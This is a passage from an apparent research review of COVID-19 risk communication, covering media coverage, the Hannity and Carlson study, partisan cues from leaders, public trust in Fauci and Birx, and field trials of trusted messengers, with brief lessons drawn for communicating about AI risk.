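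People's reactions can then do damage of their own. In 1987 scrap collectors in the Brazilian city of Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine. The radioactive material inside contaminated about 250 people and killed four. More than 100,000 people queued to be checked, hotels elsewhere in Brazil turned away guests from the city, and shoppers stopped buying the region's produce. Other hazards cause too little alarm. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, causes thousands of lung cancer deaths a year in the United States, and few homeowners think about it.

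The theory describes such episodes better than it predicts them. The word "amplification" also implies a correct starting level of alarm, which nobody knew in February 2020. *Opinions as Facts* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2022) points out that for much of that month news outlets, politicians of all kinds and even Fauci suggested the virus would probably be contained.

Television coverage grew very quickly once that view collapsed. Bursztyn and colleagues cite an estimate that the pandemic took up 10 to 15% of airtime on cable networks in mid-February and slightly more on broadcast networks. The share began to climb steeply in the last week of the month and levelled off at about 70% by 16 March. The outbreak was growing quickly too, so these figures can't show how much of the public's alarm came from the coverage.

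### Bad news in every outlet

American coverage of COVID-19 was unusually negative. *Why Is All COVID-19 News Bad News?* (Sacerdote, Sehgal and Cook, 2020) measured the tone of about 20,000 English-language articles and television transcripts from the United States, Britain, Canada, India and Australia. It found that 91% of stories in major American outlets were negative, compared with 54% in major outlets abroad and 65% in scientific journals. The Independent's *Is the media making you feel worse about Covid?* reported slightly different figures of 87% for national American outlets, 51% for outlets abroad and 53% for regional American media. Regional and national outlets were covering the same country's epidemic, so its severity does not readily explain the gap between them.

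The tone of news coverage hardly changed with events. Sacerdote and colleagues found that stories about rising cases outnumbered stories about falling cases by 5.5 to one, even in periods when new cases were falling. Coverage of vaccine trials and school reopenings was also negative. Major outlets ran more stories about Trump and hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug he promoted as a treatment, than about all the companies and researchers working on vaccines combined. Their readers strongly preferred negative stories, so editors had a commercial reason to keep publishing them.

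The effect on readers is less clear. The researchers classified language, so an accurate report of a thousand deaths counts as negative. They did not test whether readers became more frightened or more careful. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Perspectives on U.S. Media Coverage of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), it is uncertain whether American outlets over-reported bad news. American outlets also promoted masks and other protective behaviour more than foreign outlets did.

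Tone did not vary with the politics of an outlet's audience either, so it can't explain why Democrats and Republicans came to see the danger differently. Stories with the same negative tone can leave readers afraid of different things, such as the harm of closing schools or the harm of opening them.

Americans paid less attention to COVID-19 news even as it became more negative. In Pew's surveys, fewer were following it very closely by June 2020 than in late March. Some had probably just learned what they needed to know. But people also became less cautious, and this happened faster in some places than in others. Barbalat and Franck (2022), in *Association of Republican partisanship with US citizens’ mobility during the first period*, found that residents' mobility increased more over time in more Republican areas.

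### Two hosts on one network

People who doubt a danger may seek out programmes that play it down, so a link between viewing and behaviour doesn't show that a programme changed anyone's behaviour. Comparing Fox News viewers with everyone else is especially unhelpful because the two groups differed in many ways before the pandemic. Bursztyn and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing the audiences of two Fox programmes, *Hannity* and *Tucker Carlson Tonight*.

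Tucker Carlson and Sean Hannity hosted the two most popular cable news programmes in the country, with about four million viewers each. The programmes ran back to back, and both hosts were conservatives who broadly supported Trump. The researchers analysed every transcript from 2019 and found that the two programmes had chosen similar topics and covered them in similar ways. Carlson gave much of his programme on 28 January 2020 to the virus and kept returning to it throughout February, while Hannity barely mentioned it until the end of that month. Hannity then played down the threat and accused Democrats of using it against the administration. By mid-March, after Trump had declared a national emergency, the two hosts were treating the virus with equal seriousness.

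To check their own impression of the difference, the researchers paid five people per episode to read the script and say whether the host had indicated that the virus was likely to kill or seriously sicken many Americans. Carlson scored above Fox's other evening programmes for almost the whole period, and Hannity scored below them.

On 3 April the researchers surveyed 1,045 Republicans aged 55 or over who watched Fox News, asking when they had first changed their behaviour because of the virus. Hannity's viewers reported doing so four or five days later than viewers of other Fox programmes, and Carlson's three or four days earlier. Most of the changes in February were modest, such as washing hands more often and avoiding large events. A delay of a few days matters when infections are doubling every few days, but respondents were recalling dates from weeks before, and the more cautious among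 them may already have preferred Carlson.

The researchers therefore used county records of cases and deaths, along with audience figures for each local television market. They measured how much more popular Hannity was than Carlson in each market and compared markets one standard deviation apart, roughly the gap between an average market and one that leaned noticeably towards Hannity. After adjusting for age, income, health, population density, voting and Fox's overall popularity, they found 4% more deaths by 28 March where Hannity was relatively more popular, and 9% more by 11 April.

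Places that preferred Hannity might still have differed in some way that nobody had measured. To deal with this, the researchers used an instrument, meaning something that nudges people towards one programme and has no other connection with the virus. Carlson was on at 8 pm Eastern time and Hannity at 9 pm. In some places more people happen to have the television on at nine. Where Fox is popular, that habit gives Hannity a larger audience; where hardly anyone watches Fox, it makes little difference to him. The instrument for each market is therefore a product:

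Z = s × f

Here *s* is the share of households watching television during Hannity's hour, excluding those watching Fox, and *f* is Fox's share of the audience outside the two hosts' hours. The researchers also adjusted for *s* and *f* separately, so a town's late-evening viewing and its preference for Fox count as evidence only in combination.

Using the instrument, the researchers estimated that a one-standard-deviation lean towards Hannity was associated with 26% more deaths by 28 March, 38% more by 4 April and 33% more by 11 April, though the last estimate is statistically fairly weak. The effect on recorded cases peaked in mid-March and then declined. The researchers trust the case figures less, because many infections went unrecorded and places that worried less may have tested less.

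The timing is the most persuasive evidence. The gap between the two hosts' coverage was widest in mid-February. The gaps in their viewers' behaviour, in cases and in deaths then peaked in that order, each about two weeks after the last. A lasting difference between the two audiences, such as worse health or more distrust of doctors, would not make the gaps rise and fall on that schedule.

The instrumental-variable estimate of the effect on deaths by 28 March is more than six times as large as the estimate from the simpler comparison, so the exact percentages may not be reliable.

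The researchers suggest two reasons: imprecise audience figures and an instrument that works best in counties with older residents. The instrument may also have nudged people towards or away from other Fox programmes. Few people had died in most counties by late March, so a large percentage could represent a small number of deaths. The comparison ends in mid-April and is only between the two hosts, so it can't separate deaths that Hannity may have caused from those that Carlson may have prevented.

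Lawyers for Fox and its liberal rival MSNBC have argued in court that viewers shouldn't take opinion hosts literally, but viewers seem to do so anyway. In December 2020, Bursztyn and colleagues asked 1,000 regular viewers of the two networks to guess an official statistic, such as the unemployment rate or the number of COVID cases, and let them pick one television clip to help. About 75% of the Fox viewers and 60% of the MSNBC viewers picked an opinion programme over a straight news programme. Raising the prize for a good guess from $10 to $100 made no difference to their choices.

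Other researchers have studied Fox News as a whole. Cable companies give the channel different numbers in different places, and people watch channels with low numbers more, so researchers can use the number as an instrument for how much Fox a place watches. With this method, Andrey Simonov and colleagues found that watching more Fox led people to stay at home less. The evidence on deaths is mixed. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, one team that used the same method found a clear increase, while Elliott Ash and colleagues found an increase that could be due to chance. The average effect of the whole network would probably be unclear if one of its biggest stars was warning viewers about the virus while another was playing it down.

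### What leaders' words changed

On 3 April 2020, Trump announced the CDC's advice on masks and immediately added that it was voluntary and that he didn't expect to follow it. Cherry, James and Murphy (2021), in *The impact of public health messaging and personal experience on the acceptance*, used clips from that press conference in an experiment. On 25 June they randomly assigned 2,813 American adults, recruited online, to watch one of three clips or no clip. They then asked participants how likely they were to wear a mask that week where it was hard to keep their distance.

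| Clip | Viewers who thought it encouraged masks | Change in planned mask-wearing among Trump's strongest supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Trump reads the CDC advice | 43% | About 5 points, which could be chance |
| He adds that it is voluntary | 19% | About 9 points |
| He also says he won't wear one | 9% | About 9 points |

Among all respondents, hearing Trump read the advice raised planned mask-wearing by 3.6 percentage points. Surprisingly, his refusal to wear a mask did no visible harm even among his strongest supporters (last row). The researchers suggest that people who resent instructions may be more willing to follow advice when someone stresses that they have a choice. But only 407 respondents strongly supported Trump, or about 100 in each group, so the difference between five points and nine means little. Respondents had also had twelve weeks to learn that he didn't wear a mask, so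 the clip gave them little new information. And since nobody else read out the same advice, the experiment can't separate Trump's effect from that of the advice itself.

Cherry and colleagues also asked whether respondents knew anyone who had tested positive, directly or through a friend. Those who did were 7 points more likely to plan to wear a mask. The difference was over 22 points among Trump's strongest supporters but only about 3 among his strongest opponents, since nearly all of them already planned to wear one. Knowing someone infected was not randomly assigned, but the pattern suggests that it can influence people more than a party signal does.

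Six days after the experiment, Trump changed his position. In a television interview on 1 July, he said he was in favour of masks and thought he looked like the Lone Ranger, a fictional masked cowboy, in one. The sociologist Bartholomew Konechni used a panel of 5,169 people who answered the same questions every couple of weeks. He compared those who happened to answer just before the interview with those who answered just after. Petrova (2026) reports in *Trump's 2020 pivot on face masks changed Republican behavior* that Republicans became 5 points more likely to say they had worn a mask, which closed about 40% of the gap with Democrats. Democrats' answers didn't change, and the effect was strongest in states where cases were rising fastest.

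Republicans' belief that masks worked did not change. In the usual sequence from warning to action, belief changes before behaviour, but here behaviour changed without a change in belief. Some of the change may have been only in what people reported, since a loyal supporter might report wearing a mask to show support for Trump. But such a supporter could as easily have said that masks work, and few did.

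Trump's words did not always have an effect. *How Bad is it?* describes an experiment, run after more than 100,000 Americans had died, that exposed people to his arguments about how serious the virus was. The arguments changed neither his supporters' views of the danger nor their intention to keep their distance from others. Challenging his account with facts about his earlier decisions made his followers support it more. The lack of effect did not surprise the researchers, because people had already heard so much about the virus.

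Evidence from Brazil shows how people reacted to a leader's words when they first heard them. In March 2020, President Jair Bolsonaro publicly dismissed the danger and challenged scientists' recommendations. In *More than Words*, Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata (2023) used the movements of about 60 million mobile phones to measure how distancing changed after he spoke. They compared the change in municipalities that had voted heavily for him in 2018 with the change elsewhere on the same days. Distancing fell in the places that supported him, and in-person card payments rose there immediately, so people were also going out to shop. The effect came from places with more access to the media, more active Twitter accounts and more evangelical Christians, who were an important part of his support.

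This is what we would expect if Bolsonaro's words were responsible. But the data describe places, so they can't show that the people who went out had voted for him. People in his strongholds may also have tired of restrictions sooner for other reasons, although that wouldn't easily explain a sudden change after he spoke.

### When a politician breaks with the party

Many American governors asked people to stay at home before ordering them to. Grossman, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Political partisanship influences behavioral responses to governors' recommendations for COVID-19 prevention*, used governors' tweets to date these requests and phone data from 3,100 counties in 49 states to measure how movement changed afterwards. Movement fell about as much after the requests as it did after the later orders, and it fell more in Democratic-leaning counties than in Republican-leaning ones.

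Democratic-leaning counties also responded more to Republican governors than to Democratic ones, so party loyalty alone doesn't explain the response. A likely explanation is that Republicans who asked people to stay at home in March 2020 were departing from the president's line, which convinced listeners that the situation was serious. Other explanations are possible. Governors tended to speak up when their outbreaks were getting worse, so some people may have been reacting to the outbreak. Democratic-leaning counties also have more office workers, who could stay at home without losing pay.

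Criticism of scientists followed a similar pattern. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran five survey experiments on more than 6,000 Americans in the late spring of 2020, when politicians were arguing over models that forecast the epidemic. Some participants read criticism of the models from Democratic politicians and others from Republicans. The Democratic criticism damaged trust in science more. Readers probably expected Republican attacks on the models and discounted them, whereas Democrats had been defending the scientists.

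The experiments also tested different ways for scientists to talk about uncertainty. Stressing it sometimes reduced trust. Playing it down increased support at first, but that gain could shrink or become a loss when the projections changed. Kreps told PsyPost that scientists should acknowledge that models are simplifications and the best estimate available. Participants answered within minutes of reading a short text, at a time when the models were still fairly new to the public. The experiments can't show whether trust would have recovered a month later, or whether anyone who lost trust stopped social distancing. Kriner thought the results might differ even a few months later, because the science had become more political by then.

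A signal from the other party can also push people the opposite way. *Descriptive norms can "backfire" in hyper-polarized contexts* reports an experiment on 990 people in which those told that nine in ten Trump supporters didn't plan to wear masks said they would wear masks more often themselves (d = 0.18). People who weren't told this already guessed that only about 8% of Trump supporters wore masks indoors, so a reminder seems to have been enough. The effect was small, and again it was on intentions.

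### When party leaders disagree about a danger

These studies suggest that leaders and presenters have most influence before their audiences have formed a view. Hannity and Carlson appear to have shifted their viewers' behaviour over a few weeks in February, while Trump's arguments about the seriousness of the virus had no effect a few months later. If party leaders are going to disagree about a danger, those who want the public to take it seriously should therefore try to reach people before they have formed a view. Contradicting a leader afterwards may only make followers more loyal.

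More frightening coverage is unlikely to bring Republicans and Democrats back together, since both saw plenty of bad news during COVID-19 and still grew further apart. A warning from a politician whose party has been playing down the danger should do more, judging by the Republican governors and Trump's change of mind on masks. It may not persuade the politician's followers that the danger is real. That hardly matters for masks, which filter the air whatever the wearer believes, but it matters more for a law, because supporters who are only following a leader have no reason of their own to keep supporting the law if the leader drops it.

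The partisan gap should also narrow when people can see the harm for themselves. Barbalat and Franck found that people in more Republican areas moved about more as restrictions tightened, but less as deaths rose. Trump's endorsement of masks had the most effect where cases were climbing, and his supporters were much keener on masks if they knew someone who had caught the virus. If American parties divide over extinction risk from AI, there will be no local cases or deaths to narrow the gap.

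This evidence is largely about two presidents, Trump and Bolsonaro, who both had unusually devoted followers and played down the same disease. Followers of a less charismatic politician might pay less attention. Concern about a danger is also not inherently partisan. In February 2020, the most alarmed host on prime-time cable news was a conservative on Fox who blamed China for the virus. His mostly conservative viewers began protecting themselves before other Fox viewers did.

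## Fauci and Birx: what a trusted spokesperson achieved

In the spring of 2020, Republicans and Democrats trusted Anthony Fauci at almost exactly the same rate, even though they disagreed about the news media, the president and how worried to be. Few campaigners on any subject have a public champion so evenly trusted across parties. It is harder to establish how much he and Deborah Birx changed people's behaviour, because pollsters often asked whether people trusted the two doctors, but researchers seldom tested whether people followed their advice.

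### How two doctors became famous

Fauci had been in public life for decades, but in April 2020 a pollster at Monmouth University remarked that very few Americans had known of him at the start of the year. People were soon making Fauci socks, eating Fauci doughnuts and singing songs about him.

Fauci and Birx reached the public mainly through the White House briefings. Trump led these almost every day from mid-March until late April, with Mike Pence, cabinet secretaries and health officials taking turns beside him. According to Courthouse News, the briefings were the White House's main way of informing the public about the virus, though the president often used them to berate journalists and critics. Viewers who wanted to know what was happening in the hospitals had to wait for one of the doctors to speak. Both doctors also held official posts, so reporters had a reason to question them every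 day, and their advice was the government's advice.

Both also had long records that journalists could describe to people who had never heard of them. Fauci's institute led the government's research on AIDS, and activists attacked him fiercely in the 1980s for the slow pace of drug trials. He responded by meeting them and supporting wider access to experimental drugs. He had advised every president since Ronald Reagan and helped George W. Bush's administration design PEPFAR, the programme that pays for HIV treatment abroad. Birx had worked in Fauci's laboratory as a young army doctor, and Barack Obama put her in charge of PEPFAR in 2014. Because both had served presidents of each party, it was hard to dismiss either as a partisan appointment.

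Their advice was short. The guidelines that the White House issued on 16 March told people to stay at home if they felt ill, work from home if they could, avoid groups of more than ten and wash their hands. A viewer could remember all of it and start the same evening. Bigsby and Albarracín found that frightening messages work better when they explain that the recommended action helps, which suggests why it mattered to have doctors explain how fewer contacts would slow the virus.

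Finally, viewers could see that the doctors did not always agree with the president. On 20 March a reporter asked whether hydroxychloroquine could prevent COVID-19. Fauci said no and called the evidence anecdotal, and Trump then said he felt good about the drug. Birx contradicted Trump less openly, but in April both doctors still argued for strict distancing while he and some of his supporters pressed to reopen the economy. The disagreement probably helped the doctors gain trust among people who distrusted Trump. In the poll that Courthouse News reported, 60% of Americans thought he wasn't listening to health experts enough.

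Trump did listen at least once. He had talked of reopening the country by Easter, but on 29 March he extended the guidelines to 30 April. Fauci said afterwards that he and Birx had gone to the president together and shown him the data. If that account is right, Trump may have been the most important audience they persuaded that month, and we can learn little from public ratings about how they did it.

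### What the polls measured

KFF (2020), a health research organisation, asked Americans on 25 to 30 March whom they trusted to provide reliable information about the virus. A few days later, pollsters asked 2,077 registered voters how well various officials were handling the response, with the results reported in Quinnipiac University's *Fauci, Governors Get Highest Marks for Response to Coronavirus* (2020). Gallup (2020) asked a similar question about institutions in the second half of April. The answers show how unusual Fauci's position was:

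| | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Fauci (KFF) | 78% | 80% | 77% |
| Trust the CDC (KFF) | 83% | 86% | 90% |
| Trust the World Health Organization (KFF) | 70% | 82% | 57% |
| Trust the news media (KFF) | 47% | 63% | 33% |
| Trust Trump (KFF) | 46% | 12% | 89% |
| Approve of Fauci's handling (Quinnipiac University) | 78% | 81% | 77% |
| Approve of Trump's handling (Quinnipiac University) | 46% | 12% | 89% |
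| Approve of the news media's handling (Gallup) | 41% | 68% | 16% |

Only 7% of Quinnipiac's voters disapproved of Fauci. He was weakest among voters under 35, a quarter of whom had no opinion of him.

Birx was less prominent. In an April poll for Fox News, 80% of voters approved of Fauci's response to the pandemic and 62% of hers. When Monmouth asked Americans which officials they trusted most to talk about the pandemic, 35% named Fauci and 14% named Birx. The Hill reported a survey from 19 and 20 April in which 38% trusted her, fewer than trusted Trump.

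These figures reflect uncertainty about Birx rather than hostility. By August, according to YouGov's *Americans are unsure if they trust Dr. Birx* (2020), fewer than a third of voters trusted her medical advice, but fewer than a fifth of any party distrusted it. About half the country had no view. Birx had the same platform as Fauci, a comparable record and much the same message, but did not become as much of a household name, so an official post and daily television appearances evidently don't guarantee that kind of recognition.

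The table also raises doubt about how much of the trust in Fauci was personal. The CDC, which had no equally well-known spokesperson, scored slightly higher than he did in both parties. Americans had wanted scientists in charge before most of them knew who Fauci was. *U.S. population trusts scientific leaders over President Trump* (Ellwood, 2020) describes a survey of 718 adults in early February, when the virus was not yet known to be spreading within the United States. Asked who should lead the response, 53% chose the director of the CDC, 16% the director of the National Institutes of Health and 13% the president. Fauci seems to have taken on a role that the public already wanted a scientist to fill, and he might have found it much harder to win trust without that existing support.

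### Trusted by both parties, heeded less evenly

Trust in a spokesperson did not determine how people saw the danger. In the early April Quinnipiac poll that found Republicans and Democrats agreeing about Fauci, 64% of Democrats but only 34% of Republicans were very concerned that they or someone they knew would catch the virus. Support for a national stay-at-home order was 95% among Democrats and 68% among Republicans.

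Democrats and Republicans were closer in their behaviour. KFF found that 95% of Democrats and 91% of Republicans had done some form of social distancing, although Democrats were more likely to have stayed at home except for essentials (90% against 74%). The share of Americans staying home from work, school or other activities had risen by nearly 50 percentage points in two weeks. The doctors may deserve some credit for this, but offices and schools were closing and deaths were climbing in the same two weeks, and a poll can't separate these causes.

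Interviews give a better idea of how people acted on their trust. The sociologist Stephanie Ternullo was already studying three small Midwestern towns, one Democratic, one Republican and one that swings between the parties. *Americans want to trust the experts on the coronavirus. That isn't easy* (Ternullo, 2020) draws on 117 telephone interviews she held between March and May with 75 residents of the surrounding counties. People in both parties overwhelmingly wanted the government to listen to the experts, meaning Fauci and Birx, and tried to follow their advice themselves. A retired Republican told her in March that a steady, scientific approach was the only way to handle the virus.

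Residents found it hard to follow the experts. They heard most of what the doctors said through journalists and politicians, whom they suspected of distorting it, and the scientific advice kept changing. During April and May, the argument about reopening became partisan. Many residents were exhausted by then and tended to adopt their own party's position, but they didn't think they were abandoning science. When they learned that many infected people had no symptoms, Democrats took it to mean that the virus was spreading through the town undetected, while Republicans took it to mean that the disease was milder than they had feared. One Republican reasoned in late April that the virus was far more widespread than experts first thought and that most healthy people recovered.

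Ternullo's interviews explain a puzzle in the polls by showing that people can sincerely admire an expert, believe they are following that expert's advice, and still reach their party's conclusion. But the 75 interviewees came from three mostly white towns and don't represent the country, and Ternullo had recruited them for a study of the election, not the pandemic.

### Watching Fauci, or a burning log

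Experiments come closer to showing a messenger effect, which is the change in a message's influence when a different person delivers the same content. *Watching Anthony Fauci on Fox News makes people more willing to engage* (Dolan, 2021) describes two experiments by Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning in which some participants watched a short television clip of Fauci and others watched a video of a burning log.

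In one clip, Fauci explained on CNBC why it was important to flatten the curve, or spread infections out over time so that hospitals could cope. Watching this clip made no significant difference to the precautions people said they would take. In the other, he said on Fox News that there was no good scientific evidence for hydroxychloroquine. People who watched that clip committed to more precautions, such as keeping their distance and using disinfectant, but their opinion of hydroxychloroquine did not change.

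So neither clip affected views on its own subject, though the clip about the drug did affect precautions. Perhaps seeing Fauci on Fox reassured conservatives that he was worth listening to in general. But the clips differed in subject as well as network, and Sanchez acknowledged that either could be responsible. The result could also be a fluke. Even a solid result wouldn't show that Fauci himself mattered, because the comparison was with a log, not another doctor, and any competent doctor giving the same information might have done as well.

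Sanchez and Dunning also surveyed 415 people and found that those with warmer feelings towards scientists worried more about the virus and took more precautions, after adjusting for politics and education. Sanchez concluded that people listen to scientists they like. The influence may also run the other way, since people who were already being careful had good reason to feel warmly towards scientists who told them they were right.

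### Fauci, Tom Hanks and Kim Kardashian

Testing whether Fauci did better than other speakers requires attaching different names to the same message. Abu-Akel, Spitz and West (2021) did this in *The effect of spokesperson attribution on public health message sharing*, with 12,194 people in Brazil, Italy, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland and the United States between 24 and 30 March 2020. They recruited most of them through Facebook advertisements. Everyone read the same paragraph recommending social distancing and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to share it on social media.

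Four of the five groups then saw a photograph of someone, with a line saying that this person was among those who had publicly supported social distancing. Each group saw a different person: Fauci, a leading politician from the participant's own country, the actor Tom Hanks (who had recently caught the virus), or the media personality Kim Kardashian. The fifth group saw no photograph or name.

| Person named | Willingness to share, compared with naming nobody |
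|---|---|
| Fauci | +0.28 points |
| National politician | −0.23 |
| Tom Hanks | −0.39 |
| Kim Kardashian | −1.57 |

Only Fauci did better than an anonymous message, and not by much (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.47). Among people older than 32, he did no better. Naming the wrong person did much more harm than naming Fauci did good. This evidence suggests that a health agency would have done better to send an unsigned message than one from a celebrity.

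The results varied somewhat by country. In the United States, where the politician was Trump, Fauci outperformed him. Among the politicians, Spain's prime minister did worst and Brazil's health minister, Luiz Henrique Mandetta, did best. The researchers used Mandetta because they couldn't find any endorsement of distancing by President Bolsonaro, whom Mandetta was resisting much as Fauci was resisting Trump.

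People who liked the person in the photograph were more willing to share the message than people who saw no name, even when that person was Kardashian. But participants rated the speakers after reading the endorsement, so some may have come to like a celebrity because they approved of the message. Willingness to share was highest for Fauci, both among people who liked their speaker and among people who were neutral.

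The researchers also measured only whether people said they would share a post, not whether they kept their distance from others. Some participants may have abandoned the survey when they saw a face they disliked, which would distort the comparison. The experiment cannot show which of Fauci's characteristics helped, such as his being a doctor, his age or his presence on television. To find out, the researchers suggest inventing speakers who differ in one respect at a time.

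### A trusted sender and an unchanged reader

Favero, Jilke and colleagues (2021), in *Messenger effects in COVID-19 communication*, tested whether people trusted the sender of a message and whether the sender changed what they planned to do. Between 27 March and 10 April 2020, they showed 1,545 American adults an imitation social media post. It reported that confirmed cases had risen by 337% in five days and asked readers to avoid crowds, wash their hands and stay at home. The post appeared to come from the CDC, the reader's state health department, the county health department, the county and the CDC jointly, or an unidentified source.

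Readers trusted the named agencies more than the unidentified source, by 17 to 19 points on a 100-point scale. They also thought the agencies more competent and the message more relevant. But none of the agencies made readers significantly more likely to say they would wash their hands, avoid other people or share the post.

This is the clearest evidence that a messenger can win trust without changing people's plans, though it doesn't quite show that the sender made no difference. The estimated effects of the CDC's name were 3.9 points on hand washing and 2.5 on avoiding contact, with margins of error of about five points either way, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Many readers had already given the highest possible answer, so their scores couldn't rise. The senders were also all agencies, represented by logos, whereas some of Fauci's influence may have come from people seeing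 him look tired, disagree with the president and explain why he was worried.

### A Nobel laureate's text message in West Bengal

In two field experiments, researchers sent messages to millions of people and then looked for changes in what they did, rather than relying on what they said they intended to do.

The larger one took place in the Indian state of West Bengal. Abhijit Banerjee, who is from the state, had won the Nobel prize in economics in late 2019. Local media covered him widely, and he chaired the panel advising the state government on COVID-19. He was not a doctor, but a physician guided the scripts.

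*Can a Trusted Messenger Change Behavior when Information is Plentiful?*, by Banerjee, Alsan and colleagues, describes the trial. On 4 and 5 May 2020, during India's national lockdown, the telephone company Reliance Jio sent a text message to about 28 million subscribers. The researchers had randomly assigned each postal area in the state to one of two texts. In 1,085 areas, with about 25 million subscribers, the text announced an appeal on the coronavirus from the Nobel laureate Abhijit Vinayak Banerjee and linked to a two-and-a-half-minute video of him. In the other 129 areas, the text announced an appeal without naming anyone and linked to a government website. For ethical reasons, every area received some information.

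The video had eight versions. Each stressed either distancing or hand washing, and either the danger to the viewer or the danger to everyone. Half also condemned shunning people who had caught the virus. All eight asked people with a fever or cough to tell their village health worker.

The researchers telephoned health workers and asked how many cases people had reported to them in the previous three days. Reports of fever were 81% higher in the areas that received Banerjee's message, and reports of coughs and breathlessness were 90% higher. These increases were from a low base. The average worker in a comparison area had heard of roughly 0.28 fevers in three days, and the message raised that to about 0.51. The calls came within five days of the texts, so people with symptoms must mostly have been infected before the message arrived, and the increase reflects more reporting rather than more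 illness. Reports of fever were still more than 40% higher in June and August.

A separate survey of 1,883 current and former village council members asked about behaviour:

- The share who had left their village in the past two days fell by 7.4 percentage points, from about 37%.
- Hand washing on returning home rose by 4.7 points, from 67.5%.
- Mask-wearing, which the videos did not mention, rose by 1.9 points, though nearly everyone already said they wore one.
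- The number of close contacts with other people did not change detectably overall, and knowledge about the virus hardly improved.

Data from Facebook also supported this finding. In the two weeks after the texts, more users had their phones switched on in the areas that received Banerjee's message than in the others, either because they were staying in the area or because they were spending more time online. This evidence is statistically weak (p = 0.074), but it doesn't depend on people answering a survey honestly.

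These are large effects for one text message, especially as the council members reported hearing about distancing about 20 times in the previous two days. Only about 1.1% of recipients watched the video, so its direct effect on viewers cannot explain a seven-point fall in travel. Either the name in the text was enough to influence people by itself, or people passed the appeal on to others.

Banerjee and colleagues favour the second explanation, because people who were not Jio customers and received no text changed their behaviour too. But hand washing rose by 8.8 points among people who hadn't received the text and by only 1.2 among those who had, the opposite of what we would expect if the message had spread from its recipients to others. People also seem to have talked about the virus less. The samples are small, so chance may have produced some of these results. After adjusting for the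 many outcomes they tested, the researchers would expect about 9% of results as strong as those for travel and hand washing to be false positives, though the evidence for the rise in reported fevers is stronger.

The eight versions of the video worked about equally well, as far as the researchers could tell. The particular argument may have mattered little because people had heard them all and needed only a reminder from someone they respected. Favero and colleagues, by contrast, thought people had so much information that the messenger made no difference. The results may differ because a famous individual can succeed where an agency doesn't, or because the Indian trial was big enough to detect a difference that a survey of 1,545 people would miss.

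We can't tell from the trial whether Banerjee himself was responsible, because the comparison areas got a website without his name instead of a video with him in it. To separate his effect from the video's, the researchers would have needed a third group that saw the same video with another speaker, but the state government insisted on using its most credible figure everywhere. Banerjee was also one of the trial's investigators, although he could hardly have influenced the health workers' records.

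### Doctors and nurses on Facebook

The American trial used speakers whom almost nobody had heard of. In November 2020 cases were rising fast and the CDC was asking people not to travel for Thanksgiving. For *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel*, Breza, Stanford and colleagues (2021) asked six doctors to record 20-second videos on their smartphones. Nine doctors and nurses made similar videos before Christmas. The Thanksgiving script began, "This Thanksgiving, the best way to show your love is to stay home." The speakers gave their name and hospital or institution, and asked viewers to wear a mask if they did visit anyone. The Christmas speakers also said why they were staying home, for example because they had seen too much suffering at work.

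The researchers paid Facebook to show the videos as advertisements in parts of 820 counties in 13 states. They ran the advertisements in three-quarters of the zip code areas in half of the counties, chosen at random, and in a quarter of the areas in the rest. The campaign reached about 12 million people at Thanksgiving and 23 million at Christmas, usually two to four times each. People watched for at least three seconds about one in eight times an advertisement appeared, and for at least 15 seconds less than one in 50 times.

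The researchers had registered three main outcomes beforehand:

1. Travel. In the three days before each holiday, Facebook users in heavy-coverage counties moved about 1 percentage point less, relative to February 2020, than users in light-coverage counties (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.6).
2. Staying at home. On the holidays themselves, about 72% of people left home in both sets of counties. The campaign made no difference.
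3. Infections. In the two weeks beginning five days after each holiday, recorded cases were 3.5% lower in areas that had the advertisements than in areas that didn't (0.7% to 6.2%).

The effect on travel is tiny, but it might be somewhat larger compared with no campaign at all, because the study compared counties where most areas saw the videos with counties where some did. The effect on infections looks surprisingly large by comparison. People may have given up the riskiest journeys, to stay indoors with relatives from another state, while those who still left home went for a walk or saw someone nearby. Breza and colleagues couldn't tell what people did once they were out. The videos might also have influenced who took a test, which affects the number of recorded cases. But cases in the two groups of areas were similar before the campaign, differed in the fortnight when an effect should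 have appeared, and became similar again afterwards, as one would expect if the videos were responsible.

The campaign worked about as well in Republican counties as in Democratic ones. After the Thanksgiving round drew some extremely hostile political comments, the researchers removed 60 rural, strongly pro-Trump counties from the Christmas round in case the videos backfired there. They found no sign that the videos had backfired, but the Christmas results leave out the places where a backlash was most likely.

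As in West Bengal, the trial did not compare different speakers. It shows that short videos by clinicians changed behaviour a little, but not whether the same words from a teacher or a bus driver would also have worked.

### Fame, expertise and local ties

Fame without expertise did not help. Hanks and Kardashian must have been far better known than Fauci in most of the six countries, yet people were less willing to share a message attributed to them than an unattributed one. Celebrities may be more useful for lending their audience to someone else. *Using Social Media to Communicate Sustainable Preventive Measures and Curtail Misinformation* recounts that the actor Julia Roberts handed her Instagram account to Fauci on 21 May 2020. She then had 8.8 million followers, and the CDC had 852,000.

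Expertise without fame seems to have been enough for the clinicians on Facebook, whose messages lasted 20 seconds and identified them by name and hospital. This is encouraging for campaigners, because there are many thousands of doctors but few experts as famous as Fauci. The agencies in the experiment by Favero and colleagues also had expertise, but they had no measurable effect on people's plans. People may respond more to a person than to an institution, or the Facebook study, with 23 million people, may have detected an effect too small to show up among the 1,545 in the experiment.

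The evidence on local ties is the least clear. Banerjee had the strongest ties and his message had the largest effects, but he also had a Nobel prize and an official role, and nobody can say which of the three was responsible. County health departments were no more persuasive than the CDC. Fauci, an American official whom many people in Spain and South Korea would barely have known, was better than the leaders of both countries at getting their citizens to share a message. Local ties may help a spokesperson who also has a reputation, but being based nearby may add little by itself.

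In both field trials, the speakers asked for something that each person could do alone within days, such as reporting a fever or cancelling a trip. Asking people to support a law is a different kind of request, and neither trial tested it. This limits what champions of AI risk can learn from the trials, whether or not any of those champions has Fauci's standing.

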